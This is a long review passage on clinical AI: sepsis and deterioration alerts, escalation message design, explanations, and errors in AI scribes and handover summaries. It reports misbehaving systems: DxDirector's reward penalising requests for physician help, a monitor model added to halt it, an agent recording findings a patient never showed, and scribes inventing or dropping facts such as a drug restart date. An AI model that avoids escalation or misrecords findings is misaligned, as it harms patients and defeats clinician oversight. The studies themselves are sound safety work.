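The best randomised evidence on deaths comes from a sepsis alert that uses no machine learning. Arabi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, introduced a simple electronic screen on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, with start dates chosen at random. The screen used breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Among about 60,000 patients, deaths in hospital within 90 days were about 15% lower with the screen, after adjustment. This suggests that a simple prediction can save lives if ward staff respond to it.

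### Nurses who carry the alert

At Duke University Hospital, the sepsis alert goes to a nurse who is not looking after the patient. Nurses from the rapid response team, which normally attends patients who suddenly deteriorate, use the Sepsis Watch application to monitor everyone in the emergency department from elsewhere in the hospital. The application shows each patient as a coloured card, from yellow for low risk to black for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis. For a red or black card, the nurse reads the patient's record and phones the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that staff order and complete each part of the treatment.

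Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors. The nurses liked the system, but the doctors were less keen. One said that every call was "completely disruptive to workflow", and even less helpful when it contained nothing new. Another knew to expect a call an hour after ordering blood cultures for a patient, because the software used that order as part of its evidence.

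The nurses had information but little standing with the emergency department doctors, because they did not work there. One said the doctors "don't know who we are". The doctors would not have welcomed being told by them to start antibiotics, so the nurses developed a routine for the call. They gave their name, said why the patient had come in, mentioned the tests and treatment already under way to show that they had read the record, and then asked whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis. Asking left the decision with the doctor, who had the authority to make it.

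Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this kind of work repair. They argue that a new AI system breaks existing arrangements between people, which somebody has to mend before the technology can work. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a discussion of that research with two Duke staff, adds that the nurses drew on what they knew of the team's schedules. If a hospital buys the software without allowing for this work, probably nobody will have time to do it.

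The arrangement also adds time before treatment. Some nurses felt uneasy about calling with so little information and waited for more to appear in the record. A doctor resuscitating another patient might be unreachable for an hour or two. The interviews show how staff experienced Sepsis Watch but not whether patients did better. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped develop it.

At two emergency departments in San Diego, a sepsis prediction system called COMPOSER sends its alerts to the patient's nurse. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, explain that emergency doctors may have 15 to 20 patients at once and might not open the right record in time to see an alert, whereas nurses open records often. The nurse has to choose a response, such as "Will Notify MD Immediately" or "No Infection Suspected". COMPOSER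 labels cases that look unlike its training data as indeterminate, which spares nurses some false alarms.

Each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month on average. Nurses closed only about 6% of the alerts without responding, and said they would notify a doctor in about 55% of cases. Patients whose nurses said they would do so got antibiotics sooner, although nurses probably passed on the more obvious cases.

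The study compared about two years before COMPOSER with five months after. In the later period, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without the alert. The reported fall of 1.9 percentage points depends heavily on that prediction, because the actual death rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%. The improvement was statistically clear at the hospital that serves many poorer patients but not at the specialist referral hospital. Duke's emergency doctors had similarly expected Sepsis Watch to be more useful in hospitals with less practice at recognising sepsis.

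Kaiser Permanente, an American health care organisation, has a team of nurses in a separate location review each AI alert before anyone contacts the hospital. Its Advance Alert Monitor uses 99 variables from the record to predict which ward patients will deteriorate, according to the review *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management*. The remote nurses contact the hospital's rapid response nurse about patients who need attention, and bedside staff never see the raw alerts.

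Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated the programme as it spread across 19 hospitals. They compared patients whose scores triggered an alert with similar patients at hospitals where the software calculated the score but did not send an alert. After adjustment, deaths within 30 days were 16% lower with the programme. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison because both groups had scores high enough to trigger an alert. But Kaiser did not randomise the order in which hospitals joined, and the result reflects the whole programme, including the extra nurses.

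Even when remote nurses screen alerts first, bedside staff can still have to assess many false ones. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* interviewed Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California. He estimated that about half of the alerts from a centralised monitoring team were false, and said that hospital policy made bedside staff assess every one, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Being right half the time is very good for sepsis software, but it may not feel that way to a nurse with too many patients. Kaiser said that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

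Newer studies have used better comparisons. CHARTwatch, a Canadian system, sent its warnings to charge nurses and bedside nurses on general medical wards. The nurses used them to decide how closely to watch patients and which nurse should look after whom. The scoping review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes how Verma and colleagues compared 13,649 admissions to those wards with 8,470 to specialist wards that had no alerts. They reported about a quarter fewer deaths outside palliative care on the wards with alerts. Deaths also fell slightly on the other wards, so some of the improvement may have had another cause.

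A trial in Korea should give firmer answers, but it has no results yet. Kim, Kim and colleagues published the protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, in October 2026. They plan to introduce cardiac arrest alerts at several hospitals in a random order.

### When an alert becomes an order

Most of the research on alerts is about getting people to respond. In a case from Nevada, staff nearly responded too readily.

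Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, described a dispute over an AI alert to Scientific American. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid and it might end up in her lungs. He told the charge nurse, who said to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

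The account comes from Hart. The hospital would not comment on a specific case, but said that AI supports the judgement of its care teams and does not replace it. *インシデント 1374* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm and near-harm from AI, lists the software's developer as unknown and dates the event to a few years before the article appeared.

Staff saw this alert, accepted it and began to act on it within minutes, but they missed what it meant for a patient on dialysis. The software may have been right that she had sepsis, since a patient can have sepsis and still be harmed by the standard treatment. A more accurate prediction would not have helped her. The protocol turned a risk estimate into an instruction, and the person who knew the crucial fact was junior to the person giving that instruction.

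The usual measures of success could make this worse. In San Diego, Boussina and colleagues counted giving more patients with very low blood pressure or septic shock the full recommended volume of fluid within three hours as an improvement. It probably was for most of those patients, but a hospital that counts only completed treatments will record a nurse's justified refusal as a failure. Boussina and colleagues also did not measure the alert's effect on patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

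A doctor happened to be within earshot of Hart. A protocol could name a doctor for the nurse to call in a disagreement, and could have staff check for kidney failure before starting fluids. The record could also let staff enter "not given, patient on dialysis" as a complete response to the alert.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Nobody has to relay an alert if it goes directly to a clinician who is with the patient and can change the treatment. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult for this situation. A large language model checks the record as the clinician fills it in and shows green for no concerns, yellow for something to consider and red for a possible serious error. The clinician must look at a red warning before continuing but can disagree with it.

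*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians read a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Clinicians using AI Consult resolved more of its red warnings after Penda began an active rollout. Early on, they left 35% to 40% of red warnings unresolved, about the same as the comparison group, for whom the software generated warnings but didn't display them. During the active rollout, colleagues who liked the tool showed others how to use it, and managers told clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved and recognised those who did well. The unresolved share fell to about 20%, while it stayed near 40% in the comparison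 group.

Part of that change may have come from clinicians getting used to the tool. A warning that turns from red to green is also only indirect evidence of better care, because the clinician might have added a missing sentence to the notes without changing the treatment. The physicians who counted errors also worked from the notes, so better documentation could have made care look somewhat better than it was. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say later that they felt no better. Staff of OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

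Even so, the early weeks in Nairobi are a cautionary example for hospitals. The recipients had the authority to act, the patient in front of them and the message on the screen. Yet until their managers and colleagues took an interest, they left more than a third of the serious warnings unresolved.

### When the patient has to carry the referral

Some AI systems, such as those used for autonomous eye screening, pass a case to a specialist who has never met the patient. Staff in a diabetes clinic photograph the back of the patient's eyes, and software checks the photographs, without a doctor reviewing them, for signs of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. If it finds any, the patient needs an appointment with an eye specialist. The specialist receives no alarm, and in practice the patient often has to accept the referral and act on it.

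Wolf and colleagues (2024) tested AI eye examinations in an American randomised trial called ACCESS, with 164 people aged 8 to 21 who had diabetes. Everyone in the AI group had an eye examination, because the software did it during the clinic visit. In the other group, which got a referral and education about eye disease, 22% had one within six months. But of the 25 people in the AI group who had an abnormal result, only 16 (64%) went on to see an eye specialist. This figure can't be compared directly with the other group's 22%, because those 25 people had been told that something might be wrong with their eyes.

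In a trial in Rwanda, Mathenge and colleagues (2022) studied 275 patients who all needed a referral. Half got the software's result and the referral on the spot, and half heard a few days later, after a person had graded the photographs. In the first group, 51.5% went to the specialist, compared with 39.6% in the second. An immediate answer helped, perhaps because staff could explain it while the patient was still in the room.

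That still left almost half of the first group without specialist care. Travel, lost wages and the cost of treatment can keep people away, and faster software does not remove these barriers. A clinic can at least keep a list of patients with abnormal results, book their appointments before they leave, and assign a named staff member to call anyone who has not been seen.

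## What should the AI tell the clinician, and in what form?

The clinician needs to know from an alert why the system is escalating the case, how urgent the case is, and what the system proposes. It also helps to know which data the system used, how old they are, what the system has already done, and what information it lacks. SBAR and I-PASS have no headings for most of these extra items, because a colleague can supply them in conversation.

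### A message about Mrs Cole

Suppose that at ten past three in the morning the monitoring software passes Mrs Cole to the night doctor. The day doctor's plan was to take a blood gas and call intensive care if she needed more than six litres of oxygen. A full message might look like this:

| Item | Message | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | See within 15 minutes. | I-PASS (illness severity) |
| Problem | Mrs Cole, bed 12, needs 7 litres of oxygen a minute, up from 4 at 20:00. Breathing rate 30, up from 22. | SBAR (situation) |
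| Request | Examine her, take a blood gas and call intensive care. | SBAR (recommendation), I-PASS (action list) |
| Background | Aged 71, with pneumonia. Intravenous antibiotics for just over a day. | SBAR, I-PASS (patient summary) |
| Assessment | Probably worsening pneumonia. Fluid on the lungs is possible. | SBAR (assessment), I-PASS (patient summary) |
| Reason for alert | Oxygen went above the 6-litre limit in the day doctor's plan. | New |
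| Age of data | Oxygen and breathing rate: 5 minutes. Potassium: 5 hours. Chest X-ray: 31 hours. | New |
| Not available | Doctors' typed notes, any drug not yet recorded, and her wishes about intensive care. | New |
| Already done | Bedside nurse alerted at 03:06. Intensive care not called. | New |
| If she gets worse | Above 10 litres, or drowsy: call the emergency team. | I-PASS (contingency plans) |
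| Reply | Accept and enter your next step, or decline. If nobody accepts by 03:15, the software rings the senior doctor. The nurse in charge is responsible until a doctor accepts. | I-PASS (synthesis by the receiver); the time limit and named person are new |

The reason for the alert is separate from the assessment because one can be right when the other is wrong. The doctor can check on the chart that Mrs Cole's oxygen went above six litres. The assessment that pneumonia is the cause is an opinion, and she would still need a doctor if the cause were fluid on the lungs.

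The ages matter because a screen can show a five-hour-old potassium result beside a five-minute-old breathing rate as if both were current. The line about intensive care keeps the doctor from assuming that the software has already made the call.

Designers can write part of the "not available" list in advance, since this software never reads typed notes. The rest depends on the patient, whose wishes field may be empty, for example. The list has to be short, because doctors soon stop reading a standard disclaimer. Software lacks many facts about any patient, so the message should name only those that could change the next step.

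How the system obtained a finding can also matter. *StrokeGuard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that guides a relative at home through a stroke check of the patient's face, arms and speech. The relative records a video of each, and software assesses it. If the speech recording keeps failing, the relative can describe the patient's speech in writing. The report for clinicians then labels that finding as a written description and gives the reason. A later written description cannot replace a result from a video.

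In the researchers' hypothetical example, a patient's relative asks whether a crooked smile would be serious. Without StrokeGuard's safeguards, an AI agent responds to the question by recording an abnormal face, although the patient has not smiled yet. A hospital doctor who received only "facial droop: yes" could not detect the error.

Twelve people tried either StrokeGuard or a paper form on an actor playing a stroke patient. Those with StrokeGuard rated the experience more highly and finished in 81 seconds on average, compared with 116 for those with the paper form. No hospital clinicians received the report in the test, so it shows only that the sender's side of the handover can work.

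### DxDirector's escalation card

*DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a message designed for when an AI system has to give up control. DxDirector is a small language model that runs a diagnosis from the patient's first vague complaint. It selects what to find out next and requests a physician's help only for things that software cannot do, such as an examination or a blood test. In training, the reward for a correct diagnosis was 10 divided by the number of requests to physicians, so it fell from 5 with two requests to 2 with five. This reward discourages requests for help, which is a good reason to let a separate model decide when DxDirector must stop.

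That second model, GPT-4o, reads each step and compares it with a list of dangers drawn from hospital policies, such as shock, a high potassium level with changes on the heart tracing, or plans for suicide. It rates the situation green or red. A red rating has these effects:

1. DxDirector halts. It can still summarise, but it orders no more tests and suggests no more interpretations.
2. The system produces an "escalation card" with the patient's complaint, the latest structured facts, and the danger rules that the case matched, including their thresholds.
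3. Control of the diagnosis passes to the physician.
4. The system waits for the physician's explicit acknowledgement before it does anything else.
5. A log records the inputs, the matched rules, the times and the acknowledgement.

The card separates findings that physicians entered from the model's inferences, and the supervising model is instructed to avoid speculation. A physician would see a potassium of 6.8 and the limit it crossed, without a theory about the cause.

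Xu and colleagues tested whether the system recognises danger by altering 500 cases from existing datasets to include urgent risks. The system caught 98.6% of the dangerous situations, and about 92% of its alarms were correct. In a second test, it flagged all ten real emergency patients, but they were all critically ill, so that test could not reveal false alarms. The researchers report no test in which clinicians received the card, so we don't know whether it helps a physician understand the case or act sooner.

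The card gives the reason for the escalation and the facts behind it, but its listed contents do not include what information is missing or a proposed next step. Control also passes to the physician before the physician accepts it, which conflicts with AHRQ's rule that the sender stays responsible until then. If nobody opens the card, DxDirector has stopped and no physician has taken over. The published description includes no time limit or second recipient, so a hospital would need to add both.

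### Two kinds of uncertainty

The word "probably" in Mrs Cole's message could mean that the case itself is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or that the model had too little relevant training data (epistemic uncertainty).

Suppose a patient has an infection for which two antibiotics are equally well supported. Software might give each a 50% chance of being the better choice. More training data would not help, because the evidence favours neither drug. The doctor needs to see both options and can choose based on side effects or the patient's preference.

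Now suppose the patient has a rare metabolic disease, and the training data included almost no one like her. The software might again give each drug 50%, but here the figures have little basis, and data from more patients with the disease could change them completely. The doctor should set the ranking aside and perhaps call a specialist.

A single confidence figure cannot distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty. Comparing the patient with the training data can help by identifying unusual cases. Disagreement between repeated runs is less informative, since either kind could cause it. Many real cases involve both, as LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge, so software may not be able to separate them cleanly.

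### What prescribers say they want

In their survey of 136 American prescribers, three-quarters of them physicians, LaRocco and colleagues described an AI agent that had escalated a prescribing decision because of low confidence. In one scenario, several drugs were defensible. In the other, the training data contained few patients like this one. About 60% of respondents said the two scenarios needed fundamentally different approaches, and 23% would have approached them in the same way. They also chose what the screen should show:

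| Preferred content | Several defensible drugs | Unfamiliar kind of patient |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs with relative confidence | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Showing no recommendation was the most popular choice for the unfamiliar patient, but it did not win a majority, and some respondents wrote that they wanted both.

The argument for withholding a recommendation is that automation bias does most harm when the advice has no sound basis. But the deferral experiment by Jabbour and colleagues showed that a blank space can also mislead clinicians. A screen that withholds advice should therefore at least give the reason, such as "few similar patients in training data". The survey's respondents did not treat a patient using either screen, so their answers cannot show which one leads to better prescriptions.

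Two-thirds of respondents (67.4%) said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without calibrated escalation, which stops the agent and passes on the case when confidence falls below a threshold. Respondents also rated safety from 1 to 5, where 3 meant about as safe as an agent with no escalation. Calibrated escalation averaged 3.7 and uncalibrated escalation 2.1. They evidently thought an unreliable safeguard was worse than none, perhaps because people would trust it.

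Respondents agreed less about who should set the threshold. About 60% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body with several kinds of members, and only 5% chose the AI company.

LaRocco and colleagues then asked who was responsible when a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI agent had prescribed. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the overseeing clinician and the patient, each from 0 to 5. In the four scenarios, the agent had either high or low confidence, and had either acted alone or escalated the case to a clinician who agreed with it.

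On average, respondents gave organisations higher responsibility scores than individuals in every scenario. The gap was smallest when the agent had reported low confidence and the clinician had agreed anyway. But the score for individuals combines the clinician with the patient, who always received the lowest score despite having consented to the AI. The comparison therefore understates how much responsibility respondents gave to clinicians.

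The agent's confidence shifted the responsibility scores slightly. When the agent acted alone, respondents rated the AI organisation 0.29 points more responsible if the agent had been highly confident. When the clinician had reviewed the case, respondents rated the clinician 0.16 points less responsible if the agent had been confident. This suggests that clinicians will accept somewhat more responsibility for a decision if they know how uncertain the system was.

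These are stated preferences, mostly from staff of one university hospital system, and they concern prescribing rather than emergencies. The survey did not test whether clinicians would accept the same responsibility with little time to review an unfamiliar patient, which is often a night doctor's situation when receiving an escalation.

### Whether explanations help

Clinicians particularly want an explanation when an AI result differs from their own judgement, according to *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview research. An explanation might reveal whether the clinician or the AI is wrong.

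The best-known test of explaining AI predictions to clinicians had discouraging results. For *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with predictions from an AI model. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians also saw explanations, which were images meant to show what had influenced the model, and 231 did not. With a standard model and explanations, diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI. With a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm.

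Newer studies have mixed results. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Correct AI predictions helped them fix mistakes, but wrong predictions sometimes misled them. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw explanations lost more confidence than those who did not. That is the desired effect, but the study was too small to be sure of the difference.

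The kind of explanation also affects how often people agree with the AI. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants agreed with the AI 76% of the time when it explained its advice with examples, and 63% when it showed how much each feature had contributed. Greater agreement helps patients only when the advice is right. If examples are simply more persuasive, they will also lead clinicians to accept more wrong advice.

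The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that whether the AI was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI had more consistent effects than explanations did. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describes one study in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. But the same review also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found very reassuring.

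An urgent escalation nearly always involves time pressure, so the safest explanation is one the clinician can check quickly, such as "oxygen went above six litres". A fluent paragraph on why pneumonia is the likely cause takes longer to read and is harder to verify.

### Which opinion comes first

Hospitals can also choose whether clinicians see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Early trials simply gave physicians access to a chatbot. Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), found that physicians with GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage in diagnosing written cases over physicians with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 74% for physicians with conventional resources. In a later trial of treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, according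 to *AI Consilium* (2026).

One suggested reason for the disappointing first result was that physicians had little practice with the chatbot. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) therefore customised GPT-4 to structure the exchange and tested it with 70 physicians on the same cases. One group saw the AI's diagnoses first, while the other wrote down their own answers before seeing the AI's. The system then generated a comparison of the two opinions, with criticisms of each, which the physician could discuss before giving a final answer.

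Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with conventional resources only. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference. But the group that saw the AI first scored significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9%.

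The 75% came from the first answers of physicians who later saw the AI's opinion. When they answered again, they had both the AI's advice and a second look at the case. The trial had no group that took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the case.

Having the physician go first did not guarantee an independent second opinion from the AI either. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the answer still seems to have influenced it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first. When the AI went first, its list fully overlapped with physicians' initial diagnoses in only 3% of cases. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) studied the same problem in eight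 models and found that a clinician's reasoning can change the AI's later output for better or worse.

A physician could easily mistake this for confirmation. Software can avoid the problem by generating and storing the AI's opinion before the model receives the physician's, and displaying it only after the physician has answered. This keeps the AI's opinion independent without relying on the model to follow an instruction.

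Giving their own answer before seeing the AI's also makes clinicians harder to persuade. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

Whether that resistance is good depends on how often the advice helps and how often it harms. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) measures the share of wrong diagnoses that physicians correct after seeing AI advice and the share of right ones they abandon. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's second opinion and fell in 12. An arrangement that halved both numbers would have prevented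 six declines but lost 26 improvements. With a less accurate AI system, the same arrangement could do more good than harm.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations with live AI suggestions and 65% without them. No single order for the clinician's and the AI's assessments is clearly best, and none of these experiments tested an urgent call about a deteriorating patient.

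### How firm and how long

A firm recommendation gets a quick response but can discourage the clinician from thinking independently. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes a sepsis tool redesigned to suggest possible diagnoses and useful laboratory tests, instead of only predicting sepsis. Clinicians said it felt more like a teammate than a competitor. This finding only reflects their preference, and the open-ended design might be too slow when a patient needs treatment within minutes.

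The software can ask the doctor, without qualification, to examine Mrs Cole now, because the request is based on a limit that the day doctor set. The diagnosis is much less certain, and the doctor doesn't need it before going to bed 12. The software could withhold "probably worsening pneumonia" until the doctor has examined Mrs Cole and entered an opinion, provided that the doctor can open it sooner if Mrs Cole is getting worse quickly.

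Length requires a similar compromise. The full message is about 140 words and takes about 40 seconds to read, while the first three rows take about ten. That difference adds up when most alerts are false. Reading all 114 messages from the earlier example in full would take 76 minutes, but reading only the first three rows of each would take 19.

The short version is enough for a doctor who decides to go to Mrs Cole, because the doctor can read the remaining details at the bedside. A doctor inclined not to go needs those details more, since the old X-ray and the unread notes are reasons to doubt that she is safe. The screen could therefore let doctors accept the case from the first three rows, but show the full message before they can decline it.

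## What happens when clinicians sign or rely on what an AI has written?

A note about Mrs Cole stays in her record for years, while an alert about her matters for an hour or two. Clinicians who have never met her will base decisions on the note. When an AI system drafts it, the hospital relies on the clinician who signs it to find the mistakes.

### How a restart date disappears

Suppose Mrs Cole takes apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots), because her irregular heartbeat could cause a stroke. Her pneumonia improves, but on her sixth day in hospital she bleeds from the stomach. The ward doctor tells her to stop apixaban today and start it again in two weeks if her blood count is steady. An ambient scribe records the conversation.

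| Stage | What it says about apixaban |
|---|---|
| Bedside conversation | Stop today because of the bleeding. Restart in two weeks if the blood count is steady. |
| Scribe's draft | Apixaban stopped because of stomach bleeding. |
| Signed note | The same |
| Discharge summary | Apixaban discontinued after a bleed. |
| General practitioner's medicine list | No apixaban |

The doctor reads the draft an hour later, after seeing nine other patients. Every sentence in it is true, so the doctor signs it. When Mrs Cole goes home two days later, a second AI system writes the discharge summary from the signed notes. This system has no access to the conversation, and the recording may be gone. In *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) write that products differ in how long they keep recordings and that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate.

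Five weeks later, her general practitioner (GP) reads that the hospital discontinued apixaban after a bleed. The GP sensibly leaves it off because of that record, and Mrs Cole goes without protection against a stroke.

The error became much harder to find once the doctor signed the note. A pharmacist who compared the discharge summary with the notes would find that they agreed, because the summary came from the notes.

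Invented content can spread in the same way. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested this by adding AI-style text to old American hospital records and having language models summarise them. Cautiously worded diagnoses that the record did not support passed into the summaries, and standard quality measures did not detect them. Because the added text was synthetic, the experiment can't show how often this happens in hospitals that use AI documentation.

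### Omissions, inaccuracies and inventions

The lost restart date is an omission, because the document leaves out something the reader needed. If the scribe had written "restart in two months", that would be an inaccuracy, a wrong version of something the doctor said. An invention has no source at all. The note might say, for example, that Mrs Cole had discussed her stroke risk and decided against restarting. Researchers usually call inventions hallucinations or confabulations.

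AI summaries can contain small, plausible inventions. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary of a simulated patient record which stated that clinicians had increased a diabetes medicine because the patient's blood sugar control was getting worse. The clinicians had actually increased it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. Only the reason was false, but it might lead a later doctor to add a second drug.

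Researchers don't always classify errors in the same way. O'Kane and colleagues describe speech recognition software that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes. They class this as a hallucination, although it could equally count as an inaccuracy.

The review cites research in which 1.47% of sentences in AI notes were hallucinated, and the notes omitted relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences. Of the hallucinations, 44% were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, as were 16.7% of the omissions. Multiplying these figures gives about six serious hallucinations per 1,000 note sentences and about six serious omissions per 1,000 transcript sentences. Because a transcript is normally much longer than the note, serious omissions probably outnumber serious hallucinations.

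Omissions are also the hardest errors to see. The ward doctor could catch an invented sentence about Mrs Cole's wishes just by reading the draft. But nothing in the draft would remind the doctor of the missing restart date, so the doctor would have to remember the conversation and compare it with the note. Even a good note leaves out most of what people said, so the doctor also has to judge whether each missing detail mattered.

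AI checkers also have trouble noticing what a note leaves out, as the title of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) indicates. One prompt in that paper instructs the checker to consider each thing in the note that is worded differently from the transcript. Because this check starts from the note, nothing directs the checker to look for information the note omits.

Error counts also depend heavily on who checks the notes and how. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from the same 142 consultations. AI reviewers proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 were important enough to check. Two AI models then tried to refute each one, and 618 survived. Changing only the checking model's instructions raised the share of candidate errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes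 contained a confirmed failure. Omissions made up 23.1% of errors in this audit and 54% to 86% in earlier ones. A hospital therefore can't compare two scribes by their published error rates unless the same people tested both in the same way.

Clinicians also leave things out of their notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which nurses' notes left out half of the patient problems they had discussed aloud. They also cite a direct comparison in which AI omitted less than clinicians but added more irrelevant or invented detail.

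A Veterans Health Administration comparison had the opposite result on completeness. According to HealthDay's *ACP* (2026), Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five standard consultations to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers. The human notes scored higher in every case, and the AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness. In a case of acute back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. Writing from a recording is probably easier than writing up a patient between appointments, so the human notes may have been better than ordinary clinic notes.

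### The quality of AI-written handovers

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) reports an early test of AI-written handover notes from a New York emergency department. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to write the note that goes with a patient to a ward. Fixed rules copied test results, vital signs and medicines from the record, and the model wrote the history, possible diagnoses and plan. Three emergency physicians rated the AI's note and the original physician's note for 50 patients. For the safety ratings, they assumed nobody would edit the AI's note.

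| Measure | AI note | Physician's note |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Overall safety, out of 5 | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Missing information rated one step below life-threatening | 8.7% of ratings | 0% |
| Faulty logic rated one step below life-threatening | 7.3% of ratings | 0% |

The physicians found few hallucinations, and judged that those posed little or no risk. Missing information and bad reasoning were the main dangers.

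Automatic scoring produced the opposite result, with the AI notes scoring well above the physicians' notes. Two of the three scoring methods measured similarity to reference notes that the researchers had improved by hand, and the model was trained on notes improved in the same way. A hospital that relied on those scores would have concluded that the AI wrote safer handovers than its doctors.

Another New York emergency department tried GPT-4 summaries in the I-PASS format for 50 patients in 2024. Genes, Simon and colleagues, in *Generative AI Summaries to Facilitate ED Handoff*, report safety concerns in 6% of cases. Clinicians noted missing medicines, test results or other essential details in six responses, and disagreed with how the AI had described the patient's stability, vital signs or tests in eight. A wrong stability rating could do more harm than a missing blood result, because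 the ward doctor could see the wrong patient first. The emergency staff sending the patients, rather than the ward teams receiving them, rated the summaries.

Stanford's MedAgentBrief pilot, which ran from August to October 2025, used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every night the system drafted a summary of each patient's stay and emailed it to the physician, who could choose whether to use it. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the system produced 1,274 summaries and that the 11 physicians used its text in 57% of 384 discharges.

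The physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They judged that 88 could not have caused harm even if left unedited, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. Two investigators later decided that this summary posed no risk either.

The omissions were mostly of three kinds: plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, and details that the summary mentioned but did not emphasise enough. Mrs Cole's apixaban could easily fall into the first group, since her heart rhythm was unrelated to her pneumonia. The researchers said that physicians could spot the omissions when they reviewed the summaries. But physicians also counted the omissions, so the 25% excludes any they overlooked. Most of the feedback (88 of the 100) also concerned summaries that physicians had chosen to use, and the ones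 they rejected may have been worse.

Surgeons at Children's Health in Dallas use an AI tool that summarises their notes for intensive care nurses, and nurses who receive these handovers assessed them. In *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026), the nurse leaders who ran the project reported on 117 summaries. The AI versions scored higher than the surgeons' own in seven of nine areas, including thoroughness, usefulness and internal consistency, but they were not always accurate or up to date.

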